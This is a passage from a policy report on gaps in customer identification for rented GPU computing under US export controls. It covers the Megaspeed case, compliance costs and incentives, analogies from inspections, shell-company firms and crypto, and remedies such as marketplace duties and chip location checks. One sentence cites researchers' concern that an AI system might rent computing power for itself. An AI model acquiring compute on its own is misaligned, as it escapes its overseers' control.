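| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 | 45 |

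All five would pass the threshold if the chips were in one data center or in linked ones. Tencent's provider could stay below it only by splitting the chips among at least 46 unconnected sites, which would defeat the purpose of such a large order.

Tencent's chips equal about 34,000 H100s in TPP. If they ran as one cluster at 40% of top speed, they could do the 10^26 operations specified in the 2023 executive order in about 85 days. INF Tech's chips would need a year and a half, and the Brisbane servers more than three years. The training threshold that Heim and Egan supported would therefore have covered Tencent but probably no one else in the table.

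### Megaspeed

The largest case, still unresolved, is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out the computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of the hardware between 2022 and 2025 and, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, calls it Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. At the 2024 price of an H100 server, about $32,000 per GPU, that would buy more than 140,000 GPUs, about eight times Vast.ai's total. The real number was probably lower, since newer chips cost more.

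Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* attributes both facts to the Financial Times.

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes an October 2025 New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Most lawyers thought that renting out chips in Malaysia or Singapore was legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a license was illegal. Only the rentals belong to the cloud KYC gap, and Megaspeed had no obvious need to disguise them.

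In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible export violations. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that a Malaysian subsidiary allegedly kept receiving large shipments for eight months, though Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

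Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Authorities have not found that it broke the rules, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says*. Singapore also investigated the company's former chief executive and found too little evidence of a crime.

The dispute over who owns Megaspeed is the part of its case most relevant to customer identification. The company began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and by that November they belonged to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Singapore's government nevertheless believes the former chief executive was one of Megaspeed's key controllers, and suspects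 that she gave inaccurate information to play down her role.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS thinks some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Both statements could be true, because people who hold no shares can still control a company. If it is this hard to establish who controls a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, a marketplace is unlikely to find out who controls a customer that wants eight GPUs for a weekend.

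### Why the known cases are so large

The documented rentals went mainly through identifiable companies with contracts and physical premises. Even Aw's customer, who paid through a blockchain, used a single cluster in a professional data center. This fits the argument that small sellers cannot serve the customers who matter, but the pattern could have other causes.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company had little legal reason to seek out an obscure seller. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) similarly argues that data centers in Southeast Asia had little need to smuggle chips into China when they could apparently sell computing time there lawfully. The companies that hid their identities were mostly getting around Amazon's or Nvidia's policies. Customers' behavior while large contracts were open to them is a poor guide to what they will do when those contracts need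 a license.

The cases also provide little evidence about a glut, because most of the capacity was new. Indosat had its customer before it bought the racks, and Aw was raising money for a cluster with a particular customer in mind. Huang and Lin describe a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of servers for them. Chinese demand created the supply in these deals. In a glut, owners of existing capacity would be looking for customers and may find different ones.

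Reporters can also trace a data center full of Nvidia servers more easily than a small rental, through customs records, loans, company filings and employees who talk. When a start-up in Shenzhen rents 16 GPUs on a marketplace, the record is an entry in the platform's accounts, and until recently the rental would hardly have been newsworthy.

Physical smuggling suggests how much open records can miss. C4ADS searched procurement and trade records and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, plus 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, but US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over chips allegedly worth billions. Rented chips should be even harder to count, because customs records can show that a server has arrived in Malaysia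 but not who logs in to it.

However, the size of the marketplaces limits how much computing power could be rented there secretly. If Chinese companies had secretly rented every machine on Vast.ai, including those with gaming cards, they would still have had far less computing power than Tencent got from one supplier. Akash could not have supplied even the smallest rental in the table.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to io.net and Aethir, because nobody seems to have checked their much larger totals. It also doesn't apply to mid-sized resellers and brokers, who can hold a few thousand GPUs each and rarely appear in any public list. Aw and the fund manager in Malaysia both belonged to this group. Among small and little-known sellers, only these mid-sized resellers and brokers have demonstrably supplied restricted companies with computing on a scale that the remote access rule would count.

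## Whether price competition erodes compliance

A GPU seller that follows identification rules spends staff time checking customers and loses the business of those it turns away. The cost of a check is negligible on a large contract but can exceed the revenue from a small rental. Turning away a large customer is far more expensive, and the cost depends mainly on whether another customer would rent the machines.

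### What a check costs

The Commerce Department estimated that, under its 2024 proposal, an operations manager would need about 20 minutes to collect and verify a new foreign customer's details. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overhead, each check would cost a covered company about $39.

Most of the other costs depend little on the number of customers. Reading the rule and writing an identification program would take about $11,200 of managers' and lawyers' time. After that, a company with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend at least $3,900 on checks, $4,900 on updating the program and $1,700 on an annual certification, or about $105 per account. A company with only 20 new foreign accounts would pay about $370 per account.

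The department estimated the cost to the whole industry at about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because the department did not know how many resellers there are. It counted only staff time at American companies, so the estimate leaves out identity-checking software, foreign resellers' costs and sellers' lost business.

Renting one H100 for two hours costs about $5.50 at Akash's November 2026 average price, so a $39 check costs seven times as much as the rental. A marketplace keeps only part of the rent. If it takes a quarter of $2.60 per GPU-hour, a new customer has to rent for 60 GPU-hours before the marketplace earns back the cost of the check, and many never will. Software could probably do most checks for much less than $39, but any check adds a step at which customers can give up.

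The cost of a know-your-customer check is negligible on a large contract. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour costs $20.6 million. If the seller spent 100 hours of a manager's time and 40 hours of a lawyer's on tracing the customer's owners, the bill would be about $18,000, less than 0.1% of the rent. A seller who skips the check on a contract of this size is therefore not doing it to save the cost of the check.

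### What it costs to refuse a customer

Suppose a company whose ownership is unclear asks for those 1,000 H100s. If the seller accepts, it earns the rent p minus the running cost c for each of H GPU-hours. If it refuses, another customer may take the machines at the same rent. Let u be the chance that nobody does and the machines stand idle. The gain from accepting the doubtful customer is then:

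u(p − c)H

A thousand GPUs running for a year provide 8.76 million GPU-hours. The table shows the gain, in millions of dollars, at three rents: the contract prices of March 2026 and October 2025, and a hypothetical $1.00 in a deep glut. It assumes a running cost of 50 cents per GPU-hour.

| Rent per GPU-hour | u = 0.05 | u = 0.25 | u = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| $1.70 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
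| $1.00 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In a shortage, refusing the customer costs the seller about $0.8 million, because a replacement is almost certainly waiting. If there is an even chance that the machines will stand idle, refusing costs $8.1 million at the same rent, which is about the yearly cost of paying off the servers over four years. The same formula covers delays. A seller that is sure of a replacement but waits three months for one loses a quarter of the year's income, as in the middle column.

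Low prices reduce the temptation to accept a doubtful customer, because each rented hour earns less, but idle machines increase it. A glut usually brings both, and in this example the idle machines have the larger effect. A seller that goes from the top left of the table to the bottom right gains nearly three times as much from a doubtful customer, even though the rent has fallen by more than half. "Price competition" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem, since a market with low rents and full data centers would put little pressure on compliance.

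The formula leaves out price premiums and debt, both of which could increase the pressure. A customer with few other suppliers may offer more than the market rent. An extra 20 cents per GPU-hour would be worth $1.75 million over the year, and the seller would gain it even in a shortage. An owner who will lose the servers after missing a loan payment may value the rent at more than its face value.

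A careful seller also turns away some lawful customers, since a company can have confusing ownership for innocent reasons. If one in five doubtful customers is restricted, a seller that refuses them all gives up four lawful contracts for each prohibited one. Losing the lawful contracts does nothing for export control, but the seller can avoid it only by investigating further or by risking a sale to a restricted customer.

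### Penalties and the chance of detection

The seller has to weigh the gain against what it would lose if the government found out, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Under the 2024 proposal, the civil penalty for a violation could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations would be crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The Export Control Reform Act sets similar maximums for violations of the export regulations, which include the remote access rule.

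The maximum legal penalty, twice the value of the example contract, is about $41 million. If that were the seller's only loss, accepting the customer during a shortage would be profitable only if the chance of the penalty was below 2%. If the machines had a 50% chance of sitting idle without the customer, accepting would be profitable at any chance below about 20%. A regulator may also settle for much less than the maximum. If the penalty were a tenth of the maximum, or about $4 million, a seller with the same 50% chance of idle machines would profit from the contract even if it was certain to be caught.

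The maximum penalty may not deter small sellers. A government is unlikely to investigate a rental of 48 GPU-hours, which brings in $125 at $2.60 per GPU-hour, or to demand the maximum penalty for it, which is at least $250,000. A host who expects no investigation will ignore the penalty, even though a one-in-2,000 chance of paying it would make the rental unprofitable on average. A two-person reseller that leases its machines also has few assets to lose, and its owners could close the company and start another.

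Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes how the government would detect noncompliance under the 2024 proposal. Each provider would have to certify its program every year, list its foreign resellers and state how many accounts belong to foreign customers it has not verified. The department could then choose companies for an assessment based on risk, or request an audit. It could also obtain a foreign reseller's written program within ten days of asking. An American provider that learned that a reseller had no program would have to close the reseller's account within 30 days unless the reseller fixed the problem.

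The certification would make it harder for a provider to neglect its checks, because it would then have to admit skipping them or have an employee sign a false statement to the government, which is a separate offense. But the department would mostly learn about companies that file, and a marketplace host who has never heard of the rule would not file.

The remote access rule does not require annual certification. The supplier's duty to ask about a data center's customers partly substitutes for it, mainly when the data center buys chips. For machines inside the United States, no general rule requires sellers to identify their customers, so a seller there risks a penalty only if it violates sanctions or some other control.

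#### Losing access to chips

For a growing neocloud, the worst penalty may be being unable to buy more chips. Suppose a company plans to add 5,000 GPUs and expects each to earn 50 cents an hour beyond all its costs. Losing that expansion would cost about $22 million a year, or $88 million over four years, which is more than twice the maximum fine in the example. Adding this loss to the fine lowers the break-even chance of detection from about 20% to about 6%, still assuming an even chance of idle machines.

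The threat of losing chip supply is strongest when chips are scarce and rental prices are high. In a glut, a company with idle machines does not want more, and if it does need some, it can buy them used. The threat is therefore weakest when a company gains most from accepting a doubtful customer. It also means little to a reseller that owns no hardware.

### Lenient car inspections in New York

These calculations show sellers' incentives, but sellers may be more honest or more cautious than those incentives suggest. No study seems to have examined how GPU sellers treat questionable customers when business is slow. The closest large test of how competition affects rule-breaking comes from garages that inspect cars.

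New York State licenses private businesses to test cars' emissions. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs and may choose another station next time. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared stations by the number of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighborhood and year.

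Each additional competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth.

Denser areas could have higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, and Bennett and colleagues tested several of these. Stations that inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility, did not become more lenient when more stations operated nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. The effect disappeared for cars from 2001 or later, whose stricter testing standard made it harder for mechanics to fake a pass. These results are consistent with stations bending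 the rules to keep customers who might leave.

New stations responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. But without competitors nearby, new stations were stricter and passed fewer cars than established ones. By the study's estimates, a new station became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five competitors, and most stations had far fewer.

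Enforcement was fairly active throughout. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, which, together with customer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licenses and suspend 109. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. If that range is roughly right, the number of competitors explains only a small part of the cheating. Stations with no competitor nearby also have a reason to cheat, because they want their customers to come back.

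Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They treat this as a sign that tests were manipulated. Stricter customer checks could likewise produce tidier files without changing which customers a seller accepts.

#### How far this applies to GPU sellers

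New York fixes the price of a vehicle inspection, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study. Stations cannot offer drivers a discount, so they compete by passing cars more leniently. GPU sellers can cut their prices, which should make leniency less important to them as a way to compete. But they have little room for further cuts once the rental price approaches the running cost, and a discount cannot win a customer whom the rules exclude.

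Customers' motives also differ, since every driver wants to pass, while most GPU renters have nothing to hide and only want to start quickly. A station annoys the owner of every car it fails, but a GPU seller that asks for a passport may lose only a few impatient customers. Competition may therefore affect GPU checks less for ordinary customers and mainly for the few who cannot pass an honest check.

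The comparison with stations that have a fixed set of vehicles applies better here. A neocloud whose machines are all under five-year contracts has little reason to compete for a doubtful new customer, while a new reseller with empty servers has a lot of reason to do so.

Other evidence suggests that competition doesn't always encourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which companies under more competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. But the inspection study is the closer comparison, because a restricted customer benefits directly when the seller skips a check, as a driver benefits from a false pass, while a company's customers gain nothing when its workers get hurt.

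### Firms that sell shell companies

The best evidence on identity checks themselves comes from firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice depends on the firm that formed the company asking for identification. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and buyers can order one by email.

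For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to buy a shell company. They sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries and asked what documents each firm required. They varied the customer's apparent nationality and business and added details to some emails. They assigned these versions at random, so differences in the replies show the effect of the changes.

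The firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for none at all. One firm told a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing that it would form a company anonymously for an extra $25. Many firms never answered, some perhaps because they were screening out strangers. The emails also ended before any sale, so a few firms might have asked for documents later.

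Two results are most relevant to the gain formula. Firms asked for certified documents much less often when the customer offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. They complied no more often when the customer's email mentioned the rules, or even the penalties for breaking them, than when it didn't. The second result suggests that firms already knew they were unlikely to be caught. It does not prove that penalties are useless, because mentioning a penalty in an email does not make an inspection more likely.

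Some warning signs drove away the more careful firms. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that mentioning the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies but also reduced compliance. A suspicious customer who keeps asking is therefore left with the less careful firms, and people fear the same will happen with GPUs.

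Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In several countries that license and regulate these firms, almost every firm asked for identification. The United States did not regulate them, and a search there found 1,785 firms, nearly half the sample. Competition evidently does not prevent good compliance when somebody supervises the sellers.

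Rules without that supervision did much less. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) discusses a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with 5,400 approaches to a pool of more than 6,000 firms. Many countries had adopted stricter ownership rules in the meantime, but the preliminary results showed no clear improvement in compliance, and it may have become worse.

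The market for shell companies resembles the small end of the GPU market, with thousands of little-known firms selling a cheap product online to strangers. But shell-company buyers are paying partly for confidentiality, whereas GPU renters mainly want computing power. Asking for a passport therefore probably drives away a larger share of customers from a shell-company firm than from a GPU seller. The experiment also did not measure how much competition each firm faced, so it is better evidence that small sellers neglect checks than that a glut would make their checking worse.

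### Banks and crypto exchanges

Banks are at the opposite extreme, because governments license them, inspect them and can close them. Competition did not stop countries from adopting strict laws for them either. Findley and colleagues track 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015 and find that by the end even the jurisdictions with the weakest laws were stricter than most of the strictest had been at the beginning. In the 1990s many people had expected countries to compete for money by relaxing their rules.

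In the same paper, the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, complains that most banks and supervisors take a "tick-box approach" and neglect the real risks. Every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks, has been involved in a money-laundering or similar scandal at some point. These banks were large and profitable and had big compliance departments, so hyperscalers and large neoclouds may also fail to check customers properly, even though they are easy to supervise. However, we can't tell from the scandals how many bad customers the banks turned away.

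A crypto exchange is closer to a GPU marketplace, because customers sign up online and can easily switch to a competitor. Binance, the largest exchange, let many customers open accounts with little more than an email address until 2021. It had already become the market leader by November 2023, when it pleaded guilty in the United States to violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay more than $4 billion and stayed in business.

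The case fits the calculation above, in which early growth can be worth more than a penalty that arrives years later, but one company's experience cannot establish what competition does to a whole industry. The case also shows that the US government can eventually punish a global online platform that has no proper American headquarters, at least when the platform is large enough to justify the effort.

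### Pressure from customers, lenders and Nvidia

Some of a GPU seller's business partners would lose money if it broke the rules, so they have their own reasons to insist on checks. A large customer that depends on one neocloud does not want a government investigation to interrupt its work. Losing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars would cost the neocloud more than the fine. A seller with such a customer can afford to refuse suspicious buyers, and a seller that hopes to attract such a customer has a reason to keep clean records.

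Much of this pressure concerns data security rather than export control. It also weakens in a glut if large customers need fewer suppliers, as with Microsoft's reported plan to cut its list of neoclouds. Providers dropped from such a list have idle machines and one less reason to be careful about compliance.

Lenders can be stricter. The law firm Katten advises them to examine a borrower's export-control risks before lending and to make violations a potential event of default, which would let the lender demand early repayment. It also suggests that issuers of securities backed by data centers consider telling investors about the remote access rule. Lenders already seem to be paying attention, as a loan for chips meant to serve ByteDance was reportedly put on hold.

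A lender's interests differ somewhat from the government's, however, because once the servers are installed, the lender also wants them to earn enough to repay the loan. If the borrower's only interested customer is a company of uncertain ownership, the lender may prefer to accept a plausible document. Insurers could add similar pressure by asking about customers before they cover a data center, though there is little public sign of this so far.

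#### Nvidia's 51% condition

Nvidia has the most direct influence because data centers need its chips. On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times cited five sources in reporting that Nvidia had demanded that data centers sell most of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny the report to the news agency AFP, but said that American policy encourages every cloud to build on American technology and "to win business everywhere they can".

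Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally. Nvidia had also cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half. The cut may matter more than the 51% figure, because a company that fears losing its place on the list has a strong reason to please Nvidia even without a written rule.

Nvidia's condition only loosely limits Chinese use. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that triggers the remote access rule. In a small data center, the condition is almost the same as the Bureau's older test, under which no restricted-country company may be the primary user, except that Nvidia's condition counts all Chinese customers together. It is unclear whether Nvidia measures the share by revenue or by computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's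 *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* expresses doubt about how effective the condition has been.

A quota on Chinese customers should encourage some checking, because a data center has to know which customers are Chinese to follow it, but it could also reward operators for not looking too closely. An operator at 49% has to turn away the next Chinese customer, unless that customer signs up as a Malaysian or Singaporean company. One Malaysian data center asked a Chinese developer to sign through a local company after Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits. A quota could lead more operators to do the same, particularly if they have empty machines and few other customers.

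Restricted buyers are also willing to pay a great deal. Udinmwen reports that a B300 rack sells for about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China. Shipping one there is smuggling, a much more serious offense than careless renting, but the price difference still suggests that some Chinese customers would pay well over the market rent for access abroad. In the shell-company experiment, extra money made sellers stop asking for documents.

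Nvidia wants to avoid a scandal that brings tighter export controls, but it also earns money from every data center that expands, including those with Chinese customers. During a shortage it can drop a suspicious buyer and sell the same chips to someone else. In a glut it would have unsold chips, and it would lose revenue by refusing a buyer, just as a neocloud does by refusing a renter. Nvidia's willingness to police data centers has not yet been tested in a glut.

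None of these partners has much influence over a small reseller that leases its machines by the month or a host who bought used servers with savings, because such sellers have no anchor customer or lender and do not buy from Nvidia. The platform or supplier they depend on can still impose checks, but it may also have idle machines to rent out.

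## Ways to narrow the gap and what they would cost

To reach small sellers, lawmakers and researchers have proposed requiring companies further up the supply chain to identify customers, or building a check into the chip. A glut of chips would make both remedies harder to apply, because many chips will have new owners by then and the original supplier will have no control over them.

### Making the marketplace responsible

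A final version of the 2024 proposal could treat any platform that takes the renter's order and payment as the provider, whoever owns the machine. Nobody seems to have drafted such a clause, but it would suit those who want a broad definition of a cloud provider. It would cover platforms such as Vast.ai and spare their hosts the paperwork.

Making the marketplace identify customers would also be much cheaper than making each host do it. At the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 per check, Vast.ai could identify all of its 120,000 customers once for about $4.7 million. If hosts had to check the renter every time, the checks for Vast.ai's 700,000 monthly rentals would cost them up to $27 million a month.

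Egan and Heim want providers to make sure that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly because an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself.

Platforms might respond by moving abroad or by changing their business so that they no longer count as providers. The law could still cover any platform with American hosts or customers, and the Binance case shows that the US government can punish a foreign platform, at least a big one. The crypto industry's experience shows that it is harder to stop platforms from restructuring to avoid the rules.

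This duty depends on the rental, not the chip's history, so it would still apply if a host bought a server at a bankruptcy auction and had never dealt with Nvidia. Its weakness in a glut is that owners can also find customers through brokers instead of a platform.

### What happened in the crypto industry

Governments have already required some online intermediaries to identify their customers. In 2013 the US Treasury's financial-crime agency announced that crypto exchanges were money transmitters, which have to identify their customers. The Financial Action Task Force followed with international standards in 2019. Under its "travel rule", an exchange that sends coins to another exchange must also send the names of the payer and the recipient. Countries were slow to adopt this rule, and nearly a third of those that answered a Task Force survey in 2024 still had no law implementing it.

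LocalBitcoins, a Finnish website where people traded bitcoin with each other, was much like a GPU marketplace. It introduced identity checks and ended in-person cash trades in 2019, when Finland began to regulate crypto companies. A platform that only brings strangers together can therefore run checks. LocalBitcoins closed in 2023 and blamed a slump in the market, so it is hard to tell how much business it lost because of the checks.

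Another exchange, ShapeShift, began asking customers for identification in 2018 and was able to stop in 2021 by changing its service so that customers traded through decentralized exchanges instead of with the company. A GPU marketplace could likewise become a website that only displays offers from a blockchain.

#### Protocols with no operator

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' coins to make them hard to trace. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022. Its website went offline and its use fell sharply, but the program kept running because nobody could change or switch off its core code. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned that code and so it was not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

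Prosecutors had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges.

The court was interpreting the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the basis of the 2021 order on cloud customers. The ruling concerned sanctions, not customer identification, but it suggests that a court might not let the Commerce Department impose duties on software that nobody controls.

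Akash is easier to regulate than Tornado Cash because it depends on GPUs, which have owners, physical locations and electricity bills, and because people maintain its software and website. Similarly, the Financial Action Task Force's 2021 guidance does not treat software as a provider, but it may treat people who control or sufficiently influence a service as one.

Checks at the website would miss orders that customers place directly on the blockchain. To cover these, the government could prohibit hosts from bidding on an order unless an approved company had identified the wallet's owner. This would be hard to enforce, although Akash had only 61 active hosts to monitor in June 2026.

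Politics may be as much of an obstacle as technology. In December 2024 the US government issued a tax rule that would have required operators of decentralized exchange websites to report their customers' trades. Congress repealed it the following April.

### Payment companies and token exchanges

Regulators could require payment companies to report large payments for GPU time, or to pass the payer's verified name to the seller, much as crypto exchanges do under the travel rule. Nobody seems to have worked this out in detail for GPUs. Such a rule would reach sellers that other rules miss, as long as a company handles the payment at some point.

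Large customers would be easy to notice on a small network like Akash. Renting enough H100s to pass the remote access threshold would cost almost six times as much per day as all Akash renters combined spent on an average day in 2025.

An exchange that sells Akash's tokens sees only the purchase, not how the tokens are used. Most buyers may be investors, and a customer can receive tokens from someone else. The public record of leases can help an investigator trace a customer after a rental, but it does not prevent the rental.

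Payment duties don't depend on who owns the chips, so they would still apply in a glut. But the reporting limit would need to be reviewed, because falling prices let a customer rent more for the same money. A limit of $100,000 a month covers about 59 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour and 139 at $1.00.

### Passing duties down the chain

The remote access rule already makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centers about their customers. The US government had also been imposing KYC requirements project by project and through deals with other governments, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

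The next step would be to require each data center to write the same duty into its contracts with resellers, and each reseller to pass it on to the next. The 2024 proposal does some of this for foreign resellers of American cloud services. A clearer definition could also cover a reseller that buys from another reseller.

Each company would depend on the honesty of the next one, and some have a reason to lie. The Malaysian data center that asked a Chinese developer to sign through a local company would probably have supplied records that looked in order. Audits are the usual answer, and Tan suggests triggering one whenever a renter exceeds a certain amount of computing, which would focus the effort on the largest customers.

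This chain's survival in a glut would depend on whether its links are leases or sales. Heim and Egan point out that a cloud provider can change or end a customer's access at any time, while a supplier has no control over a chip after selling it. So even in a glut, a neocloud could cut off a careless reseller that leases from it, though it might be reluctant to lose the rent.

A second-hand sale gives the original supplier no such power. The new owner has the same legal duties under the remote access rule but may not know about them. Abroad, the seller of used servers would apparently have to ask for the buyer's KYC records, as Nvidia does. A lender that sold a bankrupt neocloud's servers to 60 buyers would have to request records from each of them.

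The government can also act against a particular company. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Suppliers need a license to send these companies controlled chips, including used ones. But the companies keep the chips they already own, and a small reseller could start again under another name.

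### Full checks for large rentals only

Light checks for small rentals would spare most customers a full ownership check. For example, a seller might require only a confirmed phone number and a traceable payment for fewer than 64 H100s, and the full check for 64 or more. At $2.65 per GPU-hour, 64 H100s cost about $122,000 a month, so few students or hobbyists would need the full check.

This cutoff is about a twelfth of the remote access threshold. A company from a restricted country that rented 63 H100s from each seller would need 13 sellers to exceed the threshold without a full check. This would be inconvenient but much easier than splitting up a frontier training run.

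Crypto regulation has the same problem with small transfers. The Financial Action Task Force lets countries apply lighter travel-rule requirements to transfers below about $1,000. The European Union has applied its version to transfers of any size between crypto companies since the end of 2024, because lawmakers worried that people would split large transfers into small ones.

GPU sellers could address this concern by keeping a running total of what each customer rents, which Egan and Heim recommend anyway. This would also let them spot a customer who rents a few chips for a very long time.

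The lighter tier should depend on the size of the rental, not the size of the seller. If small sellers were exempt no matter how much one customer rented, they could supply the same medium-sized customers that the remote access rule targets. A rental-based tier would also work better during a glut, when new owners enter the market, as long as the limit is set in chips or computing power rather than dollars.

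### Adding up a customer's rentals

Each of the 13 sellers in the example would see only a modest order unless they compared records. Heim and Egan propose that they do this through private set intersection. In a common version of this method, two companies encrypt their customer lists with secret keys, exchange the encrypted lists and encrypt each other's lists again. A name on both lists produces the same code in each.

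Heim and Egan would use this only for customers close to the threshold, to find out whether they also rent a lot elsewhere. They suggest that companies send their regional usage figures to the government rather than to each other, which could reduce the antitrust problem.

Limiting the comparison in this way protects most customers' privacy, but it also makes it hard to detect customers who split their computing into small rentals from many sellers. A customer who rents a twelfth of the threshold from each of 13 sellers exceeds it in total without coming close to it at any one seller. To find that customer, the sellers would have to include much smaller rentals in the comparison. The shared records would then reveal more about lawful businesses, such as which start-up had suddenly doubled its computing.

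Matching also requires identical entries. If a company signs up with one seller under its own name and with another through a Singapore subsidiary, the codes won't match unless both sellers have entered the same parent company. Pooled reporting therefore depends on sellers identifying their customers well.

A pool of the 84 GPU providers that Nanos and colleagues reviewed would cover about 95% of the market. The remaining sellers would be hard to recruit, and a glut of GPUs could add more of them. A marketplace could report to the pool for all its hosts, but an independent reseller that had just bought used servers would first have to find out that the pool existed.

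### Checks built into the chip

A check built into a chip stays with it after a sale. Congress is considering such checks mainly to stop smuggling.

A location check can measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. CSET puts the best possible accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

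#### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

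The department could choose location signals, inspections or statements from the companies that have the chips, so the mechanism would not have to be in the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

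Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last key lawmaker agreed in early December 2026 to add the act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. If the one-year limit stays in the final text, chips may not need a mechanism until about the end of 2027. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies remotely using chips in overseas data centers.

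The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, replied that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

Rehman, who has no legal background, has a different objection to the inspections option. The text calls for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

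A location check does not show who is using a chip, which is a bigger problem for customer identification. The 2,304 chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia were where they were supposed to be. At most, a government could use location records to learn which small owners have chips and whom to ask about their renters.

#### Nvidia's tracking software

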